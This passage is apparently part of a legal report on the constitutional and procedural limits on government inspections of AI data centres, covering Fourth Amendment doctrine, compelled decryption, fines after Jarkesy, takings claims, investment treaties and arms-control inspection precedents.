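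Lu reports that the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people against officials who work out what such a message means. His critics reply that, unlike a language, which anyone can learn, a modern encryption key is impossible to guess. Lu adds that Kerr was writing before the Supreme Court's decisions on GPS trackers and mobile phones, in which the justices paid much more attention to how people use technology.

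Kerr has a point, but it matters less after *Chatrie*. Even if encryption adds nothing to a customer's rights, the customer may still have rights in the underlying files, as Kagan's comparison suggests. The dispute would matter most if the agency already held an encrypted copy lawfully, for example because it had taken a drive under a warrant for the operator's logs and found the developer's encrypted files on it as well. On Kerr's view, officials could then try to break the encryption, while on Lu's, that would be a new search requiring fresh authority. Congress could settle this by requiring a judge's permission before anyone decrypts a customer's files, an arrangement similar to the sealed tape in *Bernh Larsen*.

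### When the operator searches for the agency

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. An operator that looks through a customer's files for its own reasons may break its contract but does not violate the Constitution. It becomes a government agent, bound by the amendment, if it searches mainly to help the authorities.

Appeals courts use several tests to decide whether a company's search counts as the government's. Most depend on whether the government compelled or knew of the search, and whether the company had its own reason for it. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit therefore held that Google had acted privately when it scanned a user's files. In another case, the court accepted that Microsoft had its own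 reason to search because such images could damage its reputation.

By the same reasoning, the operator would not become the government's agent by reporting large training runs it already knew about. That reasoning would not cover a duty to search customers' data for dangerous models. The big cloud companies monitor their machines for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train. The companies could say they were enforcing terms of use that already forbid harmful activity, but a court might not believe them if the checks began on the day the law took effect.

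Gorsuch took a similar view of Google's role in *Chatrie*. He thought the government's search began when it compelled Google to go through users' data, before any officer read the results.

Even after a genuinely private search, officials may not look further than the company did. The appeals courts disagree about files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits treat opening such a file as looking further than the company did. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it, partly because the software in those cases reliably matched known images. No software can yet identify a dangerous model from its power use with similar certainty. If the operator's system flagged the fourteen-week run in the example, the agency could read the alert, but it would probably need a warrant to open the developer's files.

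### Consent through terms of service

The operator could try to get customers' consent through terms that let inspectors see whatever customers put on its machines. Courts disagree about whether this works. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scans of his online storage by accepting its terms. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that people kept their rights in their emails even though the provider had reserved a right to access them. A federal court in New York thought that a passing mention of law enforcement in the terms was not enough for consent, but that a clear statement that the company would actively help the police could be.

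Kerr, whose view of encryption would help the agency, sides with customers on consent. He thinks terms of service should have no bearing on it, and notes that most people scroll past them. Lu finds that the big three providers leave customers in control of their data and do not say they will monitor it for the police, so Lu doubts that the present terms would count as consent.

A licensing law could require every operator to use clearer terms. This would help with usage logs, because customers could no longer claim surprise, but it would help less with content. If every large data centre had to use the same clause, a developer that needed 30,000 chips could not avoid it by going elsewhere, and a judge might well doubt that its agreement was voluntary. The patients whose scans the hospital group processes would have made no agreement with the operator.

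### Orders to build a way in

When only the customer holds the encryption key, the operator has no readable data to hand over. Google similarly says that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History data, which it moved from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. A compute agency in this position might order the operator to build a way round the encryption.

Lu argues that such an order would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Lu treats computer code as a form of expression. A company that has promised never to open its customers' files would have to write code that contradicts the promise.

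Ordinary reports are much easier to defend. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. The time of a training run and the number of chips it used would qualify. An operator's opinion on whether a customer's model could be used for hacking probably would not, because it requires judgment on an uncertain question. Courts would then apply a stricter test. An agency should therefore collect the facts and make that judgment itself.

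The First Amendment argument against forced decryption is weaker than the Fourth Amendment argument for protecting the files. Because code makes a machine do something, a judge could treat the order as a rule about how a product works. Even if the judge accepted that the order compelled speech, the government might be able to justify a narrow one aimed at a grave danger.

More simply, the agency can get a warrant and demand a readable copy from the developer, which holds the key. Nobody would have to write new code or weaken the encryption that protects the hospital group. The developer would know about the demand and could contest it, but it could also delete files unless the agency had first secured a copy of the encrypted data.

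### Legal risk by type of data

The table estimates how likely a US court would be to block an agency's demand made without a warrant or other prior review. It assumes that a statute clearly authorises the demand and that data centres are not closely regulated. An operator could ask for prior review of any demand in the table, so "low" means the demand would probably survive that review with little change.

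| Data | Main objection | Risk | Safer way to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw of the whole building | It may duplicate existing reports | Low | A regular report that the licence requires |
| Number and serial numbers of chips | Inspectors may have to enter to check them | Low for a report, higher for a visit | A register, with a warrant for entry if the operator refuses |
| Customers' names and payment details | The operator's right to prior review | Low | A written demand that the operator can contest |
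| Usage logs | A long period reveals business plans | Low to medium | Named customers and dates, with a reason for each |
| Readings from individual chips | Constant collection, and trespass if the agency attaches a device | Medium | The operator's own meters, a justified interval and an end date |
| Volume of data between chips | Trespass, and fear that the device can read content | Medium | A counter that cannot read the data |
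| Camera images | They capture staff and screens | Medium to high | A fixed view of the racks, without sound |
| The operator's opinion of a customer's model | Compelled speech | Medium to high | Facts only, which the agency assesses itself |
| Encrypted copies of customers' files | Unsettled law on decryption | High | A sealed copy that officials open only with a judge's permission |
| Customers' code and training data | The customer's privacy and property | High | A warrant addressed to the customer |
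| Patient records and law firms' files | Privacy of people outside the dispute, and legal privilege | Very high | Exclusion from the inspection unless a judge finds a specific need |
| Model weights | The customer's property and most valuable secret | Very high | Tests on the customer's premises under a warrant, with no copy leaving the site |

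## How an operator challenges an inspection and what a court can order

The operator in the example can object at several stages. A judge can narrow or stop a visit before it happens, but afterwards can usually deal only with the consequences, such as a fine or whether the evidence can be used. The table follows the dispute through the American courts.

| Step | Who can take it | The inspection meanwhile | What a win would stop |
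|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing entry | Operator | Waits until the agency goes to court | One visit |
| Objecting to a records demand | Operator; customers if a statute or judge lets them | The records stay where they are | One demand, or part of it |
| Objecting to a warrant | Operator | Usually goes ahead | One visit |
| Suing over the statute | Operator; customers who face a real threat to their data | Goes ahead unless a judge issues an injunction | An inspection power, possibly everywhere |
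| Contesting a fine | Operator | Is over, or still blocked | One fine, or the agency's way of imposing fines |
| Contesting the loss of a licence | Operator | May continue | One decision |
| Excluding evidence | Anyone whose own rights the search violated | Is over | Use of the evidence in one case |
| Claiming money | Owners of the property; some foreign investors | Goes ahead | Nothing, though it raises the cost |

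### Refusing entry

Under *Colonnade*, inspectors without a warrant would have to leave and go to court if the operator refused them. The operator should refuse in writing and state its objections, because a manager who shows inspectors round may have consented to the visit. The operator could also let inspectors count the chips but withhold the logs, which would help it look reasonable to a judge.

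An operator that refuses an inspection risks a fine, because a court may decide that the inspectors needed no warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties may not be so heavy that companies dare not test a law in court. But in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) it rejected a mine owner's similar complaint about daily fines, because they became payable only after full review. A compute statute with very large daily fines would be safer from such a challenge if the fines stopped accumulating while a judge considered a serious objection.

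Customers may not know that the agency has asked for their data. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the target of an investigation has no constitutional right to be told when an agency demands records from someone else. A customer would have to rely on its contract with the operator, or on a notice rule in the statute, to be told of a demand.

### Objecting to a records demand or a warrant

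Most federal agencies cannot enforce a written demand for records themselves. If the operator refuses, the agency asks a district court for an order. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the judge asks whether the agency has authority to make the inquiry, whether the demand is too vague, and whether the records are reasonably relevant to the inquiry. Agencies usually pass this test. The judge in the example would probably order the operator to hand over the developer's logs for the fourteen weeks and require the agency to justify its demand for the other records.

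A court challenge may take weeks or months, and an appeal can take much longer. The judge can order the operator to preserve the disputed logs in the meantime. An operator that loses and hands them over can still appeal, because a higher court could order the agency to return or destroy its copies. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), a dispute over a tax summons.

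Tax law also has a good model for protecting customers. When the Internal Revenue Service demands a taxpayer's records from a bank or another third party, it must normally notify the taxpayer, who has 20 days to ask a court to quash the demand. If the taxpayer does so, the service cannot examine the records until the court rules. Congress could copy this rule for customers' usage logs, but it would not work for a search meant to catch a training run, because the run could finish within the 20 days.

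An operator has less time to fight a warrant, since it may first learn of one when the inspectors arrive. It can file an emergency motion to quash, but the inspectors need not wait for a ruling. Some employers have refused to honour workplace safety warrants, then argued that the warrants were invalid when the government asked a court to hold the employers in contempt. An employer that loses this argument must let the inspectors in and may also have to pay a penalty. Several appeals courts have held that once an inspection is over, a company must take its objections to the agency's own review body before going to court.

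### Suing over the statute

To sue in a federal court, the operator needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy. The agency's letter should be enough. A customer must show that inspectors are likely to reach its own data. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreigners lacked standing, because they could not show that interception was imminent. The developer has a stronger claim to standing, since the agency has asked for its model. The hospital group could point to the demand for its logs, but it would have trouble proving that inspectors were about to open patient records.

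The statute may also limit where the operator can sue. In *Thunder Basin*, the mine owner had to use the review process in the mine safety law before going to court and could not start in a district court. Under *Axon v. FTC* (2023), a company can sue directly in a district court if it argues that the agency's structure is unconstitutional, for example because its judges are too well protected from dismissal. An operator that objects only to the breadth of an inspection would probably have to use the statutory review process.

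A facial challenge modelled on *Patel* would target every search that only the statute authorises. The government could not defend the statute by pointing to searches made with a warrant or in an emergency, because officials could carry those out without it. But a win for the operator would probably remove only the power to enter without prior review. Courts normally keep the parts of a law that can work without the invalid one, so operators would still need licences and inspectors could return with warrants. An argument that the agency lacks statutory authority could have a wider effect. If the agency had based its whole licensing system on an old emergency law and lost on that argument, the system would end until Congress acted.

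A lawsuit challenging an inspection can take years (*Patel* took twelve), so the operator would ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the inspections until the court decides. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the operator must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one. A preliminary injunction usually takes weeks to obtain, but a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. That order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once.

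The operator would have most trouble showing that an injunction is in the public interest. In *Winter*, which concerned naval sonar exercises that could harm whales, the justices gave great weight to the Navy's view of national security. A chip count does little lasting harm, so a judge would probably allow it. The operator would have a much better case for blocking the copying of the developer's model, because a later judgment could not undo the harm.

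An injunction might protect only the company that won it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to stop the government from enforcing a policy against people who are not part of the case. Other operators would have to join the lawsuit, bring a class action or wait for an appeals court to set a precedent. The Court did not decide whether judges can set aside an agency's regulation for everyone, so operators would have a reason to challenge the agency's inspection rules as well as the statute.

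### When the agency can impose the fine

The Seventh Amendment gives people a right to a jury in many civil cases, which limits an agency's power to fine an operator without going to court. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The commission, which regulates American financial markets, accused George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors in two funds. It tried the case before its own judge and fined them $300,000. The Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy and his firm were entitled to a jury, because the fine was a punishment and the claim closely resembled common-law fraud.

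The Court left an exception for cases involving "public rights", which agencies can decide without a jury. It did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let a federal body fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules resembled a detailed building code and had no counterpart in the common law. A fine for lying about a training run looks more like *Jarkesy*, but a fine for refusing a compute inspection looks more like *Atlas Roofing*, since the common law had no claim against a company for turning away a licensing inspector.

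Appeals courts disagree on where to draw this line, as the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains. The Third Circuit let the aviation regulator fine a company in-house over the transport of flammable paint, and the Fourth Circuit accepted similar fines on nursing homes. But the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected in-house fines on a seller of unauthorised vapes, comparing the case to old claims over "bad provisions or wine". In *Intuit v. FTC* (2026), the Fifth Circuit also set aside an order to stop deceptive advertising, even though the order imposed no fine. An operator in Texas could therefore try to use this reasoning to challenge an agency order to halt a training run.

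The Supreme Court may partly settle when federal agencies can impose fines without going through the courts in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which it heard on 10 November 2026. The department had fined a New Jersey farm about half a million dollars over its treatment of foreign workers. The justices seemed divided, and the government's lawyer called a rule that fines must always go through the courts "the nuclear option", according to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026).

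The government argues that conditions attached to a government privilege are public rights, according to the Cato Institute's *Farm Owners Accused of Labor Violations Have the Right*. If the justices accept this argument, a compute agency could probably fine any licence holder that breaks an inspection condition. Cato, which filed a brief for the farm, replies that this would amount to an unconstitutional condition. The Third Circuit had ruled for the farm because the claim resembled one for breach of contract. Congress should therefore put the duty to admit inspectors in the statute itself, so that a fine for refusing looks less like a contract claim.

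Congress can largely avoid the dispute by copying the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) procedure for imposing penalties. In 2024 the FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. Both companies paid and then challenged the orders. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T*, because the orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the case to a jury, which does not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

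The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists the features of the FCC's procedure that mattered: companies owe no interest or penalty for not paying a fine, and the FCC cannot hold an unpaid order against them in other proceedings. A compute agency with the same procedure could not refuse to renew a licence because of an unpaid fine, though it could probably rely on evidence that the operator had turned inspectors away.

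Critics think this lets agencies keep too much of the power that *Jarkesy* took away. The subtitle of the Yale Journal on Regulation's *After FCC v. AT&T* calls *Jarkesy*'s promise "hollowed out". A company may well pay a fine it could contest, to avoid a public fight with its main regulator. But the procedure also has a drawback for the agency. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) points out that the Justice Department has five years to sue and may decide not to. Because the operator can ignore the fine for years, an agency that needs to inspect a building within days would still need a warrant or a court order.

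### Losing the licence

An operator with thousands of chips on site would fear losing its licence more than paying a fine. If the government can withdraw a licence only for stated reasons, the licence holder has a property interest in it, and the Constitution guarantees fair procedure before the government takes it away. A company still applying for a licence has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

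The government does not always have to hold a hearing before it suspends a licence. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer's licence after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension but required a prompt hearing afterwards. Federal law normally gives a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the breach is wilful or public safety requires faster action. A refusal to admit inspectors would often be wilful. The operator could still ask a court to pause the decision, and it would have a good argument if it had refused only until a judge could rule on its objection.

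Customers might lose their machines without a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though many would have to move. The hospital group would be in much the same position, unless the statute required the agency to keep the group's section running.

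### Keeping the evidence out

After an inspection, the operator or developer may ask a court to exclude what the inspectors found as evidence. American courts apply this exclusionary rule mainly in criminal trials, and even there it has large exceptions.

*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) is the most difficult precedent for an operator. A Chicago detective inspected a wrecking yard under a state law that allowed searches of licensed dealers without a warrant, and he found stolen cars. A federal judge held the law unconstitutional the next day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could still use the evidence because the detective had reasonably relied on the law. The first operator inspected under a compute law could therefore persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional and still have the evidence used against it at trial.

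Customers may also be unable to exclude evidence that inspectors obtained unlawfully from the operator. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), investigators took a bank officer's briefcase while he was at dinner and photographed the papers inside, which prosecutors then used against one of the bank's customers. The search was plainly unlawful, but the customer could not exclude the evidence because the investigators had violated the officer's rights, not the customer's. By the same reasoning, the developer could not object to the use of the operator's logs, but it could object if inspectors had opened its own files, in which it has a much stronger claim to privacy.

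Outside criminal trials, courts vary in whether they exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. The Fifth Circuit held in *Smith Steel Casting Co. v. Brock* (1986) that officials may use such evidence to make an employer correct a safety hazard, but may use it to punish past violations only if the inspectors acted in good faith. By the same reasoning, a court might let the compute agency use such evidence to stop a dangerous run but not to fine the developer for it.

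### The same dispute in the European Union

If the data centre were in Ireland and the operator refused entry for an inspection ordered by an EU agency with powers like the Commission's, an Irish judge would have only the limited role that *Roquette Frères* allows.

The operator would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision. A customer could also sue if the decision affected it directly and singled it out, and the developer could probably show both. Filing the case would not suspend the inspection, and the judgment would normally come long after the visit. If the court annulled the decision, the agency could not use the evidence it had collected. This rule gives EU companies more protection than American companies have in administrative cases.

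The court's president can order interim measures within days or weeks if the company has an arguable case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has the stronger interest. Companies find it hard to show serious and irreparable harm. After Commission officials searched an Akzo Nobel site in England in 2003, the president stopped them from reading a sealed envelope of papers that might have been confidential legal advice. The president of the Court of Justice lifted that order in 2004, reasoning that the Commission could not use the papers if Akzo later won. That reasoning applies less well to a model's code than to legal advice.

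Facebook did better in 2020, when the Commission demanded every internal document that matched a long list of search terms. In an interim order, the president of the General Court required sensitive personal documents to go into a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present. The court rejected Facebook's main challenge in 2023, but the interim order had already protected the documents. The hospital group's records would be well suited to the same treatment.

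An EU agency can impose fines without a jury. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 because someone broke a seal that inspectors had left on a door overnight. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase such a fine. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an authority can impose fines of this kind itself, provided a court can fully reconsider its decision.

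Challenging the law itself is harder. An operator usually cannot sue directly over an EU regulation, so it would argue that the regulation was invalid while contesting a particular inspection. If a national agency had carried out the inspection, the operator would go to a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court takes roughly a year and a half to answer. But a ruling that the regulation was invalid would bind courts throughout the EU, so one operator's successful challenge could end the inspection power for all operators.

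### Secret evidence

The agency's suspicion might rest on an intercepted message or an informant instead of power readings. Such evidence causes little trouble when the agency applies for a warrant, because the judge hears only the government's side anyway, but it causes difficulty if the operator later asks a court to decide whether the suspicion was reasonable.

American judges can sometimes read classified evidence in private without showing it to the other side, and the emergency powers law expressly allows this. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but that the government did not have to reveal the classified evidence. An operator facing the loss of its licence could likewise ask to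 see the unclassified evidence and reply to it.

The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of the lawsuit entirely. The case then continues without that evidence, or ends if the parties cannot argue the case without exposing secrets. In a criminal trial, the judge may approve an unclassified summary instead. If the defendant needs the original for a fair trial and the government will not release it, the judge can dismiss the charges. An agency that may want to prosecute should therefore build its case on evidence it can show in court, such as the power readings.

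European courts give the company somewhat more protection against secret evidence. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the Court of Justice held that EU judges may examine secret material and decide whether the secrecy is justified. An authority cannot rely on evidence that it withholds from the court. In Britain, a judge can hold a closed hearing at which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the company's interests. Once the advocate has seen the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the company.

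### Compensation for access to the property

An operator that cannot stop an inspection may still seek payment. It can rarely get damages from individual federal inspectors for an unlawful search, because the Supreme Court has almost eliminated such claims. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

The Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) made this requirement more threatening to inspectors. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The justices held, six to three, that this was a taking in itself, even if the visits cost the owners little. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the rule might reach many ordinary inspections, including those of food products and preschools.

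The majority in *Cedar Point* said the government may require access in exchange for a benefit such as a permit. The access must have an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the regulation's purpose, according to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. Counting chips twice a year at a licensed facility should easily meet this test. Stationing a permanent inspector there with access to every customer's files might not.

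An operator could also deny that its licence is a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit from the government. By that reasoning, a compute licence would only give operators back a freedom they already had. The government would compare frontier training to selling dangerous pesticides, which the Court does treat as a privilege. The pesticide comparison seems better for a narrow law on very large installations, but not for a licence that every data centre needs.

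The exception for permits would not cover a surprise visit to an unlicensed site. For such a visit, the government would rely on another part of *Cedar Point*, under which a search consistent with the Fourth Amendment takes no property right. A warrant would therefore also protect the agency from most claims for compensation.

Equipment that inspectors leave on site may count as a taking of the operator's property, which would entitle the operator to compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a cable company's small fittings on the roof of a New York apartment building were a taking because they were permanent. But the state had set the usual compensation at one dollar, and the owner never got more. A claim over a sensor clamped to a cable would probably be worth little unless the sensor interrupted customers' work.

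### Compensation for trade secrets

Claims over trade secrets could cost the government far more. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to the use and disclosure of test data it had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the outcome depended on the protection the law gave them when the company submitted the data.

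Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data, or using it to assess a competitor's product, could be a taking. After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies knew the government might do both, so those that still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell had no takings claim.

A legislature could try to limit the compensation the government might owe by warning operators that the inspecting agency may disclose what inspectors learn. The savings would not be worth it, because operators would resist inspections much harder. The warning would also do little to limit claims over customers' secrets, because an AI developer using the data centre has not applied for the operator's licence or handed over its model in exchange for a permit. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal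 appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public, and found that permission to sell cigarettes was not enough in return. If the agency published the developer's methods, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation, which could be enormous.

A company normally cannot block an inspection by claiming that the government is taking its trade secrets. The Constitution allows the government to take property first as long as the owner can sue for compensation later, which the company would do in the Court of Federal Claims. The claim also depends on an official decision to use or disclose the secret. If an inspector leaked it against orders, the government could prosecute the inspector, but the company might not be able to show a taking.

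### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign owners may also have a claim under an investment agreement between their home country and the country hosting the data centre. At least 2,608 investment agreements are in force, and many let investors bring claims against the host government before an international tribunal, according to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*. The tribunal usually awards money and does not order the government to restore a permit. Lenders may also be able to claim if the agreement covers loans.

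The treaties commonly forbid expropriation without compensation, unfair or arbitrary treatment, and discrimination against foreign companies. Routine inspections of every licensed facility would probably breach none of these rules. A claim becomes more plausible if the agency inspects only foreign-owned sites or revokes a licence without a hearing. In *Windstream Energy v. Canada* (2016), Ontario had halted offshore wind projects because of scientific uncertainty but did little to resolve that uncertainty, so an American investor did not know whether its project could go ahead. The tribunal awarded the company 25.2 million Canadian dollars. An agency that suspended a data centre and then never finished its investigation would run a similar risk.

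Governments would usually answer that they were protecting national security. Tribunals have treated this defence inconsistently. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes two cases about the same cancelled satellite contract in India. One tribunal rejected the defence, while the other accepted that security needs explained 60 per cent of the cancellation and reduced the damages. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been pursuing a claim against Sweden since 2022 over its exclusion from the country's 5G network. A document from that case, published by italaw, records the tribunal's view that Sweden's freedom under EU law to judge its own security needs does not decide whether it broke the treaty.

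Fewer companies can bring investment-treaty claims than the number of treaties suggests. The United States has no investment treaty with China, Japan or Germany. Its trade agreement with South Korea allows claims but requires a tribunal to accept the security defence once a government invokes it. Since the *Achmea* ruling in 2018, EU law has barred investors from one member state from using such treaties against another. A company may choose where to hold its investment based on treaty protection, but Quinn Emanuel's lawyers warn that it should do so early. If it moves its shares to a better-protected country once it can foresee a dispute, a tribunal may reject the claim as an abuse of process.

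## How arms control treaties dealt with constitutional limits on inspection

The inspectors discussed so far work for the country, or the union of countries, where the data centre stands. Under an AI treaty, foreign inspectors would probably visit as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes international inspectors counting chips and setting up cameras. A government can promise other governments access to a building, but the building's owner has made no such promise and has constitutional rights. Arms control lawyers have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

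### Why a treaty does not override the Constitution

In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the military had no power to try Clarice Covert for killing her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. A court-martial had convicted her of murder without a jury, under an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try such cases. Justice Black wrote for four justices that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power on the Congress" free from constitutional restraints.

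Rotunda (1998) writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that no other justice disagreed with Black on that point, and that courts and scholars now generally accept it. He traces the opposite view to a remark in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a migratory bird treaty, and thinks people have taken the remark out of context. He concludes that if American officials would need a warrant to search a factory, the United States cannot authorise foreign inspectors to search it without one.

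Some supporters of arms control hoped that the President's national security powers would allow inspections without warrants. Rotunda found this surprising, because the owners of the inspected sites would be Americans at home, not foreign agents. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in 1972, when the Nixon administration defended wiretapping without warrants in domestic security cases.

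### Foreign inspectors on private property

*Reid* limits what the US government may do, so one could argue that a foreign inspector's visit is not a US government search. Louis Henkin, a legal scholar who had worked in the State Department, began the debate with a 1958 book, *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, and a later article, *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960). He thought the Constitution would allow a broad inspection system. But he wrote before *Camara*, so later scholars had to redo much of the analysis.

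Constitutional limits on inspection became a practical issue in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors were soon watching the gates of a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, run by Hercules, a defence contractor with good reason to cooperate. The chemical weapons ban then under negotiation in Geneva would also apply to companies that had never worked for the government.

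In 1988 two scholars came to different conclusions about whether arms control inspections of companies would need warrants. Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, argued that officials would need some kind of warrant for certain methods of verification and could not use others at all. Edward Tanzman was more willing to do without warrants. He discussed a possible foreign affairs exception to the Fourth Amendment, and a law that would stop courts from blocking inspections. In 1994 he and Barry Kellman recommended such a law, under which a company could claim damages for an unconstitutional search but could not get an injunction against it. Rotunda replied that paying damages does not cure a breach of the Fourth Amendment, and that judges would probably strike down a law that stopped them from preventing one.

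In 1991 the defence analyst Carnahan took a third position in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*. He rejected Koplow's view that foreign inspectors who had American help "would stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials". He pointed out that the United States may extradite a citizen to face a foreign trial without American safeguards. Courts had also admitted evidence from searches by foreign police, even when FBI agents supplied the tip and were present. The Fourth Amendment applied only if American officials had turned the search into a joint venture or used the foreign police as their agents. Carnahan thought an arms inspection was even less of a joint venture, since the host government would prefer that the inspectors found nothing.

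Koplow has the better argument when the owner objects. The police searches in Carnahan's cases took place abroad, under foreign law. An inspection in Ohio would depend on an American statute, and an owner who obstructed it could face an American penalty. This resembles the case of a cloud company that becomes the government's agent because the law compels it to search. Carnahan himself advised Congress to provide for administrative warrants. An official would certify, among other things, that a foreign government or international body had asked for the inspection and that the United States had not instigated it. A compute agency that secretly tipped off international inspectors could not honestly certify this.

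Another objection came from John Yoo, a law professor, who argued that the chemical weapons inspections would unlawfully transfer sovereignty to an international organisation. Testimony from the Cato Institute endorsed his view. The objection is weaker if a US judge decides whether the inspectors may enter and US officials accompany them, as American law now provides. No court has ruled on this objection.

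Foreign inspectors are also harder to hold accountable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have much the same immunity from arrest and lawsuits as diplomats, although the head of the inspecting organisation can waive it. Carnahan worried that an inspector who stole a formula might leave the country before anyone noticed, and that his own government might treat him as a hero. He suggested copying a NATO arrangement in which the host government compensates the victim under its own law, then recovers 75 per cent of the compensation from the country whose forces caused the harm. Congress adopted part of this idea in 1998 by letting companies sue the United States over property that international inspectors take or damage.

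### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance. Checking compliance is difficult for much the same reason as monitoring compute, because ordinary companies use the same materials as weapons makers. Rotunda gives the example of mustard gas, which shares ingredients with pen ink.

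For this reason the convention requires governments to declare industrial sites as well as weapons plants. It sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three schedules, from warfare agents with few peaceful uses (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate, and they give Schedule 3 plants five days' notice.

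Challenge inspections can take place at undeclared sites as well as declared ones, and Carnahan estimated that as many as 50,000 American sites might reasonably face one. According to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, once a member state requests an inspection, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority. Neither of the two states in the dispute may take part in the vote.

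The table shows the timetable for inspecting an undeclared site, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The hours run from the inspectors' arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| By hour 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
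| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| By hour 36 | The inspectors reach the boundary and begin watching the exits |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate; if they fail, the state's boundary stands |
| By hour 108 | The inspectors get access inside the boundary they requested |
| The next 84 hours | The inspection takes place, unless the state agrees to extend it |

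The state may therefore have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. For a declared plant, it could have about 39 hours, because the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arrival and the briefing may last no more than three hours. Five days is long enough to ask a judge for a warrant but too short to clear a large factory without anyone at the gates noticing. At a data centre, the delay would barely affect a chip count but would prevent inspectors from catching a training run in progress.

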